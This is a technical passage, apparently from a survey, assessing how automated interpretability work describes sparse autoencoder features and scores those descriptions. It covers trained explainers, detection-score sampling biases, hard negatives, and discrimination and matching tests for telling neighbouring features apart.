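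This result is compatible with Han and colleagues' findings. Their largest gains were in generative accuracy, which depends directly on whether the feature is active on new text. Their gains were much smaller when a judge had to predict activations from a description, which is closer to how Parkhamchuk and Payne scored descriptions. The two studies also used different explainers and features. Neither tested whether a judge could use the agent's descriptions to tell two features apart, so an agent that matched Delphi's scores might still have written descriptions that were either more or less distinctive than Delphi's.

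### Training the explainer on activation feedback

SAGE uses tests to improve one description at a time and has to start again for each new feature. He et al. instead used such tests to train an explainer to write descriptions that pass them. Once trained, the explainer can describe a new feature without any tests.

Their explainer is a copy of the language model under study, and it takes the feature's decoder direction as input instead of excerpts. The researchers give it a fixed prompt containing a placeholder and add the direction to its internal activity at that position, scaled to match the activity already there. They first train the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's default descriptions for 10,000 to 40,000 features, which teaches it the task but also passes on any vagueness in those descriptions.

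The second stage is meant to correct this. For each of several thousand other features, the explainer writes six candidate descriptions. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four texts produces. The researchers then pair the best candidate with one that scored at least 15% lower, usually the highest-scoring one that qualifies. Direct preference optimisation trains the explainer to make the better description more likely relative to the worse one. The paired descriptions are often similar, so the explainer has to learn which details matter. The researchers then repeat the process with new candidates from the improved explainer.

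One feature in Gemma 2 9B shows how much the trained explainer can improve a description. The default description was about coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. A text written from it, about buttons and labels on a web page, did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's description was about the programming language Dart, and named its core library and particular parts of it. A text with those terms activated the feature at 135.5, well above the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, 80.6. The default description could apply to many programming features, few of which are likely to be about Dart.

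Descriptions of another feature became more specific during training. The explainer described the feature as "HTML tags and their attributes" after the first stage, as the opening tag for a table footnote after one round of feedback, and as the tags for superscript text after two rounds. All of the texts written from the third description activated the feature strongly enough to count as a success, but none of those written from the first two did. The second description was more specific than the first but still wrong, so added detail alone doesn't show that a description has improved.

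The feedback favours narrow descriptions. A single strong activation is enough for a high score, so "plural nouns in recipes" could score as well as "plural nouns" for F3, even though it leaves out most of the texts on which F3 is active. F3 and F2 would then have the same description. He and colleagues found signs of this trade-off. With more candidates, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows the meaning.

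Only He and colleagues also compare descriptions across features. In their comparison with Neuronpedia, the trained explainer less often gave similar descriptions to features with very different directions. But that comparison covers only the tenth of pairs with the least similar directions, so it leaves out the hardest cases for a reader, which are neighbouring features such as those that result from splitting.

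He and colleagues give one example of two features with similar directions. Neuronpedia described the first as phrases indicating possession or ownership, and the second as instances of the word "have". The trained explainer described the first as the verb "has" and the second as forms of "have", particularly "have" and "had". A reader could use this difference to tell the features apart. But He and colleagues present the pair mainly as evidence that related features keep related descriptions, and didn't test whether a judge could match the two descriptions to the right features.

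### Describing the direction without activation feedback

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar explainer. It also receives only a decoder direction, but its training uses no activation feedback. They argue that excerpts show what a feature's examples have in common, which may not be what the feature represents. Reading the direction also avoids running the model over millions of tokens each time someone trains a new dictionary.

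This method adds a feature's direction at one layer of a Gemma 3 model, the explainer, and trains only the later parts of the model to turn the direction into a description. It uses up to 48,000 descriptions from Neuronpedia as training data. Before training, another language model checks that each feature's examples show a coherent pattern, that the description is specific, and that the examples support it. This filter should remove some of the vaguest descriptions, but it considers each feature separately. If features F1 and F2 both have the description "plural nouns" in the training data, the explainer will learn to give the same description for two different directions.

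Some of the new explainer's descriptions are more precise than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new explainer described it as "forever", which was always the most active token in the examples. Neuronpedia described another as "energetic social activities and atmospheres", while the new explainer described it as "lively atmosphere", and the most active token was always "lively". These cases suggest that a direction can contain details that an explainer misses when it summarises excerpts.

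To test the method, Meng and colleagues had a language model decide whether each new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. Their best explainer's descriptions agreed for 52.3% of features that met the same quality standard as the training data, compared with 1.6% before training. For the smallest model, agreement was below 20% on the same kind of test. Agreement is a poor measure of whether the method reduces collisions. If Neuronpedia gives two features the same vague description, an explainer that repeats it for both will agree perfectly, while one that finds a real difference may score lower.

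Meng and colleagues didn't measure how well their descriptions separate features, but some of their examples suggest that different features still get nearly the same description. The explainer described one feature as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", although their directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only 0.09. Another pair, with a similarity of 0.18, received "recent events and time" and "recent events". When the researchers reversed the directions in the first pair, the explainer described both as "lesson plan". These examples show that very different inputs can produce almost the same words, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the pairs to show that reversing a direction changes its meaning consistently.

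Features with very similar decoder directions pose the opposite problem. Shards, such as the features for "the" and for possessives, differ mainly in their encoder directions, which neither this explainer nor the one by He and colleagues receives. If F1 and F2 had exactly the same decoder direction, each explainer would receive identical input for both and could not distinguish the mathematics feature from the recipe feature. An explainer that reads excerpts could still find the difference.

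## Why the usual quality scores do not notice

Suppose feature F1 is active on plural nouns in mathematical prose, feature F2 is active on plural nouns in recipes, and both are described as "plural nouns in technical or household prose". A reader can't tell from this description which feature is which, yet both can have detection scores above 99%. McCann proves that detection scores can't reveal a shared description when the features are active on the same texts, but F1 and F2 are active on different ones. They score well because the test contains hardly any texts that would show their description to be too broad.

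### Features with identical activity

Let $T$ be the set of test texts, and let $A_f(t)$ be 1 if feature $f$ is active on text $t$ and 0 if it isn't. A detection score depends only on the description and on these ones and zeros, so it has the form

$$S(f) = s\big(E(f),\, A_f\big)$$

McCann proves that if $E(f) = E(g)$, and $A_f(t) = A_g(t)$ for every text $t$ in $T$, then $S(f) = S(g)$, because the function $s$ has the same inputs for both features. If the judge's answers vary at random, the expected scores are equal instead. McCann says a similar argument covers simulation scores, but these also depend on how strongly a feature is active, so the two features would need equal strengths as well.

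McCann concludes that detection scoring can't show whether a description separates a feature from the rest of the dictionary. But under the proposition's assumptions, no other test of when the features are active could show this on the texts in $T$. McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, requires texts on which one feature is active and the other isn't, and $T$ contains none. To separate such features, researchers would have to find new texts, or compare activation strengths or effects on the model's output.

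McCann acknowledges that exact equality is a strong assumption and falls back on an approximate version. McCann argues that features with the same label should tend to be active on the same texts, because otherwise an expert would not have labelled them alike. But an expert might well label F1 and F2 alike because both respond to the same kind of word, even though no recipe activates F1. Such collisions matter most to a reader because a better description could separate the two features. A useful explanation of the high scores therefore has to cover features whose activity differs.

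### What a random sample leaves out

Suppose F1 is active on 0.01% of texts. The description "plural nouns in technical or household prose" fits all of these and another 0.5% of texts, including those that activate F2. A judge who applies the description without mistakes takes a test with 100 texts that activate F1 and 100 random texts that don't, the numbers Paulo and colleagues used.

The judge correctly answers yes to all 100 activating texts. The description fits about 0.5% of the others, so the judge wrongly answers yes to half a text on average. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, has an expected value of

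$$\frac{100\% + 99.5\%}{2} = 99.75\%$$

In about 61% of such tests, the description fits none of the random texts and the score is perfect. But F1 is active on only about 2% (0.01 / 0.51) of all the texts that the description fits.

If the second group instead contains 100 texts that the description fits but that don't activate F1, the judge answers yes to all 200 texts. Accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, even though the description and the judge are the same.

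More generally, let $a$ be the share of texts on which a feature is active and $b$ the further share that its description fits. If the description covers every activating text, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{b}{2(1-a)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature. For a rare feature, balanced accuracy depends almost entirely on $b$, while precision depends on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. $a$ is 0.01% throughout the table.

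| Further texts that the description fits | Expected balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.995% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 99.75% | 2% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.02% |

The last row shows that detection scores penalise a description that fits a large share of all text. "Plural nouns" is probably such a description, because many short excerpts contain a plural noun. McCann imagines a score of 0.95 for this label, but with a perfect judge and random texts, a score that high is possible only if at most about one in ten of the other texts contain a plural noun. The score drops less for descriptions like the one in the second row, which fits few texts overall but many times more than the feature responds to.

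F1's rarity is realistic, because the rarest 30% of features in Paulo and colleagues' larger dictionary were each active in at most about one in 1,600 excerpts of 32 tokens.

If F2 is also active on 0.01% of texts, there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 random texts in F1's test activates F2. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the description distinguishes F1 from F2. The same calculation applies to F2's own test, so both features have the same expected score of 99.75%, as in McCann's proposition, although they are never active on the same text.

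The test penalizes a description much more for being too narrow than for being too broad. If "plural nouns in algebra" covered 90% of the texts that activate F1 and no others, its expected score would be 95%, almost five points below the broad description's. McCann expects explainers under pressure to score well to produce generic descriptions, and this difference is one reason they might. The pressure exists only where someone uses scores to choose between descriptions, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did when it tried 45 wordings. It is absent from Paulo and colleagues' main procedure, where the explainer writes its description before anyone computes a score.

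Real judges make mistakes, which hides the problem further. With 200 texts and a typical detection score of 0.74, chance alone moves the score by about three percentage points in either direction, while the broad description lowers F1 by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### Scores that do penalise broad descriptions

The result also depends on which formula turns the judge's answers into a score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets. In a test of six pictures, the neuron is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

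| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on all pictures of pets and no others, the description "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, which is the share of activating pictures that the description fits. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision, which is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do at least one of these, and only "pet" gets a perfect score.

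Balanced accuracy would also reveal the error here: "animal" scores only 0.5 because it fits all three pictures that don't activate the neuron. But if 994 pictures of furniture are added, "animal" is correct for 994 of the 997 non-activating pictures, and its balanced accuracy rises to 0.998. Its intersection over union stays at 0.5, because furniture neither activates the neuron nor fits the description.

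The paper's two tests apply this idea by altering the correct labels for a concept. The missing-labels test removes about half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test roughly doubles them by adding positive labels to random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted only falls of more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for over 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations of ideal neurons.

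Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision failed the missing-labels test. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC failed the extra-labels test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If the judge answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

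The formula for balanced accuracy explains these failures. Doubling the positive labels makes $b$ equal to $a$, so the score falls by about $a/2$. The fall is 0.005 for a neuron that is active on 1% of inputs, which is above the cut-off of 0.001, but only 0.0005 for one that is active on 0.1%. In the simulations, balanced accuracy and AUC passed every time at 1% and never at 0.1% or at 0.01%, the frequency of F1. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a test with 200 texts could not detect a fall of 0.0005 anyway. Paulo and colleagues' detection score has the same weakness, because accuracy on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts is balanced accuracy.

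Correlation passed with uniform sampling but failed with top-and-random sampling, which took 25 inputs from those with the highest activations and 25 at random. In the extra-labels test on real neurons, the score fell for 99.9% of neurons with uniform sampling and 60.3% with top-and-random sampling. If a concept is present in 0.01% of inputs, doubling its labels adds them to another 0.01% of inputs, and 25 random inputs will almost never include one of these extra inputs. The score then depends mostly on the inputs with the highest activations, much as recall does.

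OpenAI's original simulation score uses top-and-random sampling. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests this is why other researchers found that some of OpenAI's neuron descriptions had very high simulation scores but relatively low F-scores.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a score can tell units apart. The researchers took neurons with known concepts, mostly from the final layers of classifiers, and scored every neuron with every concept. They measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation with uniform sampling got 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUC 0.77, and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. Most concepts for final-layer neurons are easier to tell apart than F1 and F2, so these figures are probably optimistic for SAE features.

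A score that passes both tests would expose the collision between F1 and F2, provided that the researchers compute it over all texts in their natural proportions. The correlation between F1's activity and its broad description would be about 0.14, and the intersection over union about 0.02. In fact, if two features are never active on the same text, their intersections over union with one shared description can't add up to more than 1. Let $D$ be the set of texts that the description fits, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sets on which the features are active. Then

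$$\frac{|A_1 \cap D|}{|A_1 \cup D|} + \frac{|A_2 \cap D|}{|A_2 \cup D|} \;\le\; \frac{|A_1 \cap D| + |A_2 \cap D|}{|D|} \;\le\; 1$$

The last step holds because $A_1$ and $A_2$ have no texts in common. At least one of the two features must therefore score 0.5 or less. Balanced accuracy has no such limit, so both can score almost 100%.

A better formula doesn't help if the sample is the same. On 100 activating and 100 random texts, F1's description has an expected F-score of about 0.998, because on average it gets only half a text in 200 wrong. Researchers can correct for the sampling by giving each random text more weight, but 100 random texts are too few. The estimated precision is 100% if the description fits none of them, but 1% if it fits just one. Unless researchers deliberately search for texts that the description wrongly fits, the judge would have to read thousands of random texts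 per feature to get a reliable estimate.

### High scores without a description

Some tests also contain clues to the correct answers that are unrelated to the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such clues in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the description.

The clue comes from how the software marks tokens. In an excerpt that activates the feature, it marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation. In non-activating excerpts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so non-activating excerpts have more marks on average (3.6 against 1.9). A simple rule is to answer no when an excerpt has that fixed number of marks and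 yes otherwise.

Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The rule needs the fixed number of marks as an input. A version without this input, which uses only the marks in a test, scored 0.902 on another 500 features, where the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests for Gemma features, it was unclear whether this second version did better than the language models.

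Simulation has a similar problem. Neuronpedia's excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of activating excerpts have their peak on the ninth token. Predicting activity only on the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.732.

These rules give the same answers whatever the description is, so their answers can't show which feature it belongs to. A score of 0.9 on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the description is good. But Chen did not find that language models use the clue. One model scored about the same after Chen matched the number of marks, and the results don't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

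Chen also built excerpts without these clues and swapped descriptions between features. The average correlation for 49 features was 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with another feature's. Descriptions clearly help to distinguish a feature from one chosen at random, which will usually be about something else. F1's score would fall if its description were replaced with one about web addresses, but not if it were replaced with F2's, which is identical.

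### Random networks and partly random autoencoders

Two studies used random components to check what high scores show. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

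They sampled 100 features from each SAE and measured the AUC of fuzzing. For Pythia 6.9B, the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the control was close to chance. The gap was wider for small models such as Pythia 70M. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish trained from random one-layer models by their scores.

The random models' features were mostly simple. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, with little change from layer to layer. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word.

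One feature of a random network is active on "papers", and its description names that word. The description is accurate, and a reader could easily tell this feature apart from one for "trainers". The high scores therefore show only that a good average score isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned, not that the descriptions are inaccurate or the features hard to tell apart. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

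Some of the random networks' features have descriptions too vague to identify them. One is active on the word fragment "lat", and its description begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". That would fit thousands of features, but we can't tell from an average score over 100 features how many descriptions are this vague.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90.

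The close match came from SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. This constraint still leaves room for learning, because a direction at the limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from data, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines the texts that activate a feature, was trained without this constraint. A detection score depends only on those texts, so even a completely random decoder direction wouldn't make a feature's description wrong.

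Fixing the encoder at random values is the more relevant test for descriptions, and it made a large difference, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. So detection scores do depend on whether a feature's activity follows a pattern that words can express. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment on SAEs.

Neither study tested whether a judge could match descriptions to the right features. Korznikov and colleagues' test used random non-activating texts, so a description like the one for F1 and F2 would score well whether the SAE was fully trained or partly random.

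### How much the score depends on the test

In practice, scores for the same feature vary too much to support two uses that McCann's proposition might suggest: spotting collisions by looking for features with equal scores, and concluding that two features differ because their scores do. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on sets of roughly 250 features from Pythia 160M and the larger Apertus 8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the description.

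The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second. This correlation estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, while a value near 0 means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
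|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some of the variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. The draw of examples should matter much less, but it had a large effect. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost the same description, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but detection scores were generally unreliable across draws too. The ten features that scored highest on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict.

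The low values for detection partly reflect how little the features' scores differed. On a single draw, Pythia's detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.055. With an intraclass correlation of 0.18, two draws for the same feature would typically differ by about 0.07. So if F1 scored 0.64 and F2 scored 0.58 with the same description, they would differ no more than two tests of F1 would be expected to.

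The tests were also small. Van der Ben and colleagues used at most ten activating texts and ten others per feature for detection, a tenth of what Paulo and colleagues used. Using ten times as many texts would reduce the random error in the scores to about a third. The broad description of F1 and F2 would still score highly, because its expected score is 99.75% however many random texts the test has.

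SAE design affected detection scores much less than the choices in the procedure did. In Pythia, the design accounted for 1% of the score variation that the researchers attributed to the five factors they studied, and the collection of texts accounted for 60%. In Apertus, the shares were 15% and 46%. Zhang and Wang also report that automated scores rarely show statistically significant differences between designs.

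Wording had little effect on detection scores. This is a good property, because a judge should respond to what a description means. But an explainer could therefore give F1 and F2 different paraphrases of "plural nouns in technical or household prose". A count of identical strings would then no longer include the collision, and both features would still score about as well as before.

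## Tests of whether a description picks out its feature

A detection test for F1, the feature for plural nouns in mathematical prose, contains almost no texts that activate F2, the feature for plural nouns in recipes. A description that fits both can therefore score nearly 100%. Better tests include the texts or features that a reader might confuse with F1. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* rates correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence for a description. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples, and a description that separates the feature from similar ones.

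Such tests can be cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a detection score based on 100 texts takes about 17,000 input tokens, which comes to $588 per 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Most of the tests below cost between nothing and a few times that amount.

### Dividing the score by cluster size

The cheapest correction needs only the existing scores and the list of descriptions. McCann proposes dividing each feature's detection score by the number of features with the same description:

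$$S_{\text{adj}}(f) = \frac{S(f)}{|C_E(f)|}$$

The adjusted score is a feature's detection score divided by the number of features that share its description, so a score of 0.95 for one of the 101 "plural nouns" features becomes 0.009. If every feature in a set had the same detection score $s$, the average adjusted score would be $s \times k/N$, where $k$ is the number of different descriptions and $N$ the number of features. For the 722 hand-labelled features, which have 235 different labels, that is about a third of $s$.

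The correction lowers the score of a shared description even when it is accurate. For example, if two features are exact duplicates and share an accurate description, each gets an adjusted score of half its detection score. The correction is also easy to defeat, because adding any unique word to a description, even a serial number, restores the full score.

Uniqueness can also matter more than accuracy in the adjusted score. A useless description that no other feature shares gets 0.5, the detection score for guessing, while an excellent description with a detection score of 0.95 gets only 0.475 if one other feature shares it. Training an explainer on this score would encourage odd descriptions. Researchers can use the adjusted score to find labels that need a closer look, but it's a poor way to compare labelling methods.

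### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a text that resembles those that activate a feature but doesn't activate it. A detection test can use hard negatives instead of random non-activating texts. For example, one EleutherAI feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" scores almost 100% with random texts, but only 50% if the negatives are sentences like "the bus will stop here".

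In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negative sentences that are similar to the activating ones, and find that these falsify descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. McCann identifies the main bias as a recall bias, which favours descriptions that fit all the activating texts even if they also fit many others. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also build each description from separate components and refine it step by step with a tree-based search.

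According to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, EleutherAI's Delphi library already uses similarity search to find hard negatives for its contrastive explainer, and a test could use the same kind of texts. The search adds very little to the cost. Paulo and colleagues give a price of $0.13 per million tokens for a small embedding model. At that price, turning their entire sample of 10 million tokens into vectors would cost about $1.30, and the same vectors could be used for every feature.

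Whether hard negatives reveal a collision depends on what "similar" means. For F1, a similarity search will probably find mathematical passages without plural nouns, as it would for the contrastive explainer. A judge given the description "plural nouns in technical or household prose" correctly answers no to these, so F1 still scores almost 100%. A recipe would reveal the problem, but the search is unlikely to find one because recipes don't resemble mathematics. Scores are also hard to compare between features because some features have much closer negatives than others.

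Researchers can also write counterexamples instead of searching for them, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They are concerned that researchers often select a "reasoning" feature because it is more active on reasoning than on other text. Their analysis suggests that sparse training can keep a simple, stable cue that accompanies reasoning and lose the more varied activity behind it. They test for this by inserting tokens into texts and using a language model to help construct counterexamples. For instance, if the word "therefore" in a shopping list were enough to activate a feature, "reasoning" would be the wrong label for it.

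This approach can cover cases that no existing collection of text contains. But it still compares the feature with texts in general, so it may never include the texts that activate another feature.

### The discrimination score

The discrimination score takes its negatives from specific other features. McCann defines it as

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+) > J(t^-)\,\big]$$

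Here $D(f)$ is a set of $k$ neighbours of $f$, and $J(t)$ is the probability that the judge gives for $f$ being active on text $t$, based only on the description of $f$. The text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not the neighbour $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. Choose the $k$ features with the highest Jaccard similarity to $f$. This is the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one.
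3. For each neighbour, draw $m$ pairs of texts, each with one $t^+$ and one $t^-$.
4. Ask the judge for a probability for both texts in each pair, and compute how often $t^+$ gets the higher one.

The following table compares F1 with F2 on one pair of texts, using invented probabilities. "The roots of both polynomials" activates F1, and "slice the onions thinly" activates F2.

| Description of F1 | Judge on "roots" | Judge on "onions" | Score as defined | Score if a tie counts as half |
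|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns in mathematical prose" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| "plural nouns" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "plural nouns in recipes" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

McCann expects a description that fits both features to score about 0.5. That is right if the judge's probabilities always differ slightly, because chance then decides which is higher. But the formula uses a strict inequality, so a tie counts as a failure. A judge that answers only yes or no would tie on every pair here, and "plural nouns" would score 0, the same as a description of the wrong feature. Counting each tie as half, as AUC usually does, would make the score 0.5.

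With that change, the score has a property that detection lacks. Write $S(f \mid g)$ for the part of $f$'s score that comes from neighbour $g$. If $f$ and $g$ have the same description, the judge gives each text the same probability in both tests, and the two tests use the same kinds of pairs in opposite roles. Therefore

$$S(f \mid g) + S(g \mid f) = 1$$

If two features have the same description and one scores above 0.5 against the other, the other must score below 0.5, however good the judge is. The same is true of paraphrased descriptions if the judge treats them alike. Adding a serial number to each description doesn't help, because the judge can't use it to rank texts.

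### Which neighbours to compare

Every text that activates F1 also activates F3, the feature for plural nouns in any text. The score for F1 against F3 is therefore undefined, because there is no $t^+$. The score for F3 against F1 is also undefined, because that comparison has no $t^-$. Among the pairs with similar decoder directions that Zhang and Wang examined, about 15% were nested like this, with one feature active almost only where the other was.

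For F1, researchers could relax the rule and draw $t^+$ from all the texts that activate it. "Plural nouns in mathematical prose" would then correctly rank "roots" above "onions", while "plural nouns" would rank them equally. The same change doesn't help with F3's description. Any text that activates F1 should also get a yes for F3, so there is no correct ranking to test.

Jaccard similarity creates another problem for F1. If F1 is active on 0.01% of texts and F3 on 60%, their similarity is only about 0.0002. F1 and F2 are never active on the same text, so their similarity is zero. The procedure would choose F2 only if it ran out of features that are sometimes active on the same texts as F1. It would therefore miss the collision with F2 and get no result for the collision with F3.

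McCann mentions similar embeddings and similar decoder directions as other ways to choose neighbours, and conjectures that the ranking of scores would stay reasonably stable. F1 shows that an individual feature's score can change a great deal with the choice of neighbours. To find collisions, it would make sense to include the features with the most similar descriptions, which would immediately add F2.

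The average over neighbours can also hide a collision. If a description works perfectly against seven neighbours and no better than chance against the eighth, it scores (7 + 0.5) / 8, or about 0.94. The lowest score for any single neighbour would be more informative, but it needs more data. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each, and a judge that guesses will get all four pairs right one time in sixteen.

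McCann puts the cost at roughly 32 times that of a single detection score, because there are 32 pairs. This seems too high, since a normal detection score already uses many texts. The 32 pairs contain 64 texts, fewer than the 100 in Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate. At their token counts, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $380 if the judge read five texts at a time, as in detection, and about $1,400 if it read each text separately. Finding the neighbours would cost extra.

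### An early experiment with neighbours

McCann did not run the discrimination score with a judge, but EleutherAI had tried something similar in July 2024. Its researchers took the ten features whose decoder directions were most similar to that of the feature being described, and used the texts that activated them most strongly as negatives in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. It rose again when they used more distant neighbours.

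This is direct evidence that automated descriptions often fail to separate similar features, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Similar features are often active on the same texts, and the researchers didn't remove these. If a neighbour's text also activates the feature itself, yes is the right answer but counts as a mistake. Let $q$ be the share of the negatives for which this is true. Then even a perfect judge with a perfect description scores only

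$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

Overlap could explain the whole fall to 50% only if nearly every text from the neighbours also activated the original feature. That seems unlikely, so at least part of the fall probably comes from descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion and left removing the overlapping texts to later work. The discrimination score excludes them because it uses only texts that activate exactly one of the two features.

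### Picking the feature out of a group

In a more direct test, the judge matches a description to its feature. The judge sees ten texts that activate each of, say, eight similar features, with the sets in random order. The judge then reads the description of one feature and chooses the set it describes. The score is the share of correct choices, and with eight features, random guessing would average 12.5%.

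This accuracy can be converted into a minimum amount of information with Fano's inequality. Let $F$ be the right feature, drawn with equal probability from $k$ candidates, let $A$ be its description, and let $e$ be the judge's error rate. Suppose someone hears only the judge's choice and wants to know $F$. They first need to know whether the choice is right, which takes at most

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

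bits on average. If it is right, nothing is missing. If it is wrong, which happens in a share $e$ of cases, $k-1$ candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most $\log_2(k-1)$ bits. At the start, $\log_2 k$ bits were missing, so the judge's choice supplied at least the difference. The judge had no other information about which feature was the right one, so the description must contain at least as much:

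$$I(F;A) \;\ge\; \log_2 k - h(e) - e\log_2(k-1)$$

With eight candidates and 75% accuracy, $h(e)$ is 0.81 and $e\log_2 7$ is 0.70, so the description supplies at least 3 − 0.81 − 0.70 = 1.49 bits.

| Accuracy among eight candidates | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.60 bits |
| 75% | 1.49 bits |
| 90% | 2.25 bits |
| 100% | 3 bits |

Descriptive resolution also measures information in bits, but any eight different strings score the full 3 bits. The minimum from Fano's inequality counts only information that a judge could use. If the descriptions were eight serial numbers, the judge would have to guess, so the minimum would be 0 bits.

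This test can also handle nested features. If F1, F2 and F3 all have the description "plural nouns", the judge can be right only a third of the time on average. If F1 and F2 get more specific descriptions, the judge can match these to the mathematical texts and the recipes. "Plural nouns" then suits the remaining group best, because F3's texts come from many kinds of writing. The judge can see that variety in a group of ten texts, but not when ranking texts one at a time.

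The choice of candidates matters just as much. Eight features drawn at random from a dictionary usually concern different things, so even vague descriptions could score 100%. Identifying one feature among 131,072 takes 17 bits of information, and a test with eight candidates can demonstrate at most 3 of them. A high score is convincing only if the candidates include the features hardest to tell apart.

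Suppose researchers take one feature, add its seven nearest neighbours, and always ask about the original feature. Its texts will tend to resemble those of all the others, so a judge could pick the most typical set of texts without reading the description. The candidates would then not be equally likely, and the inequality above would no longer apply. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the group of eight features first and asking about each one in turn.

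Based on the token counts for detection, one question with 80 short texts uses nearly 5,000 input tokens, a little over a quarter of what a detection score uses. One question per feature is enough to estimate the average for a large dictionary. A reliable result for a single feature would require repeating the question many times with new texts, because each answer is only right or wrong.

### Tests without descriptions

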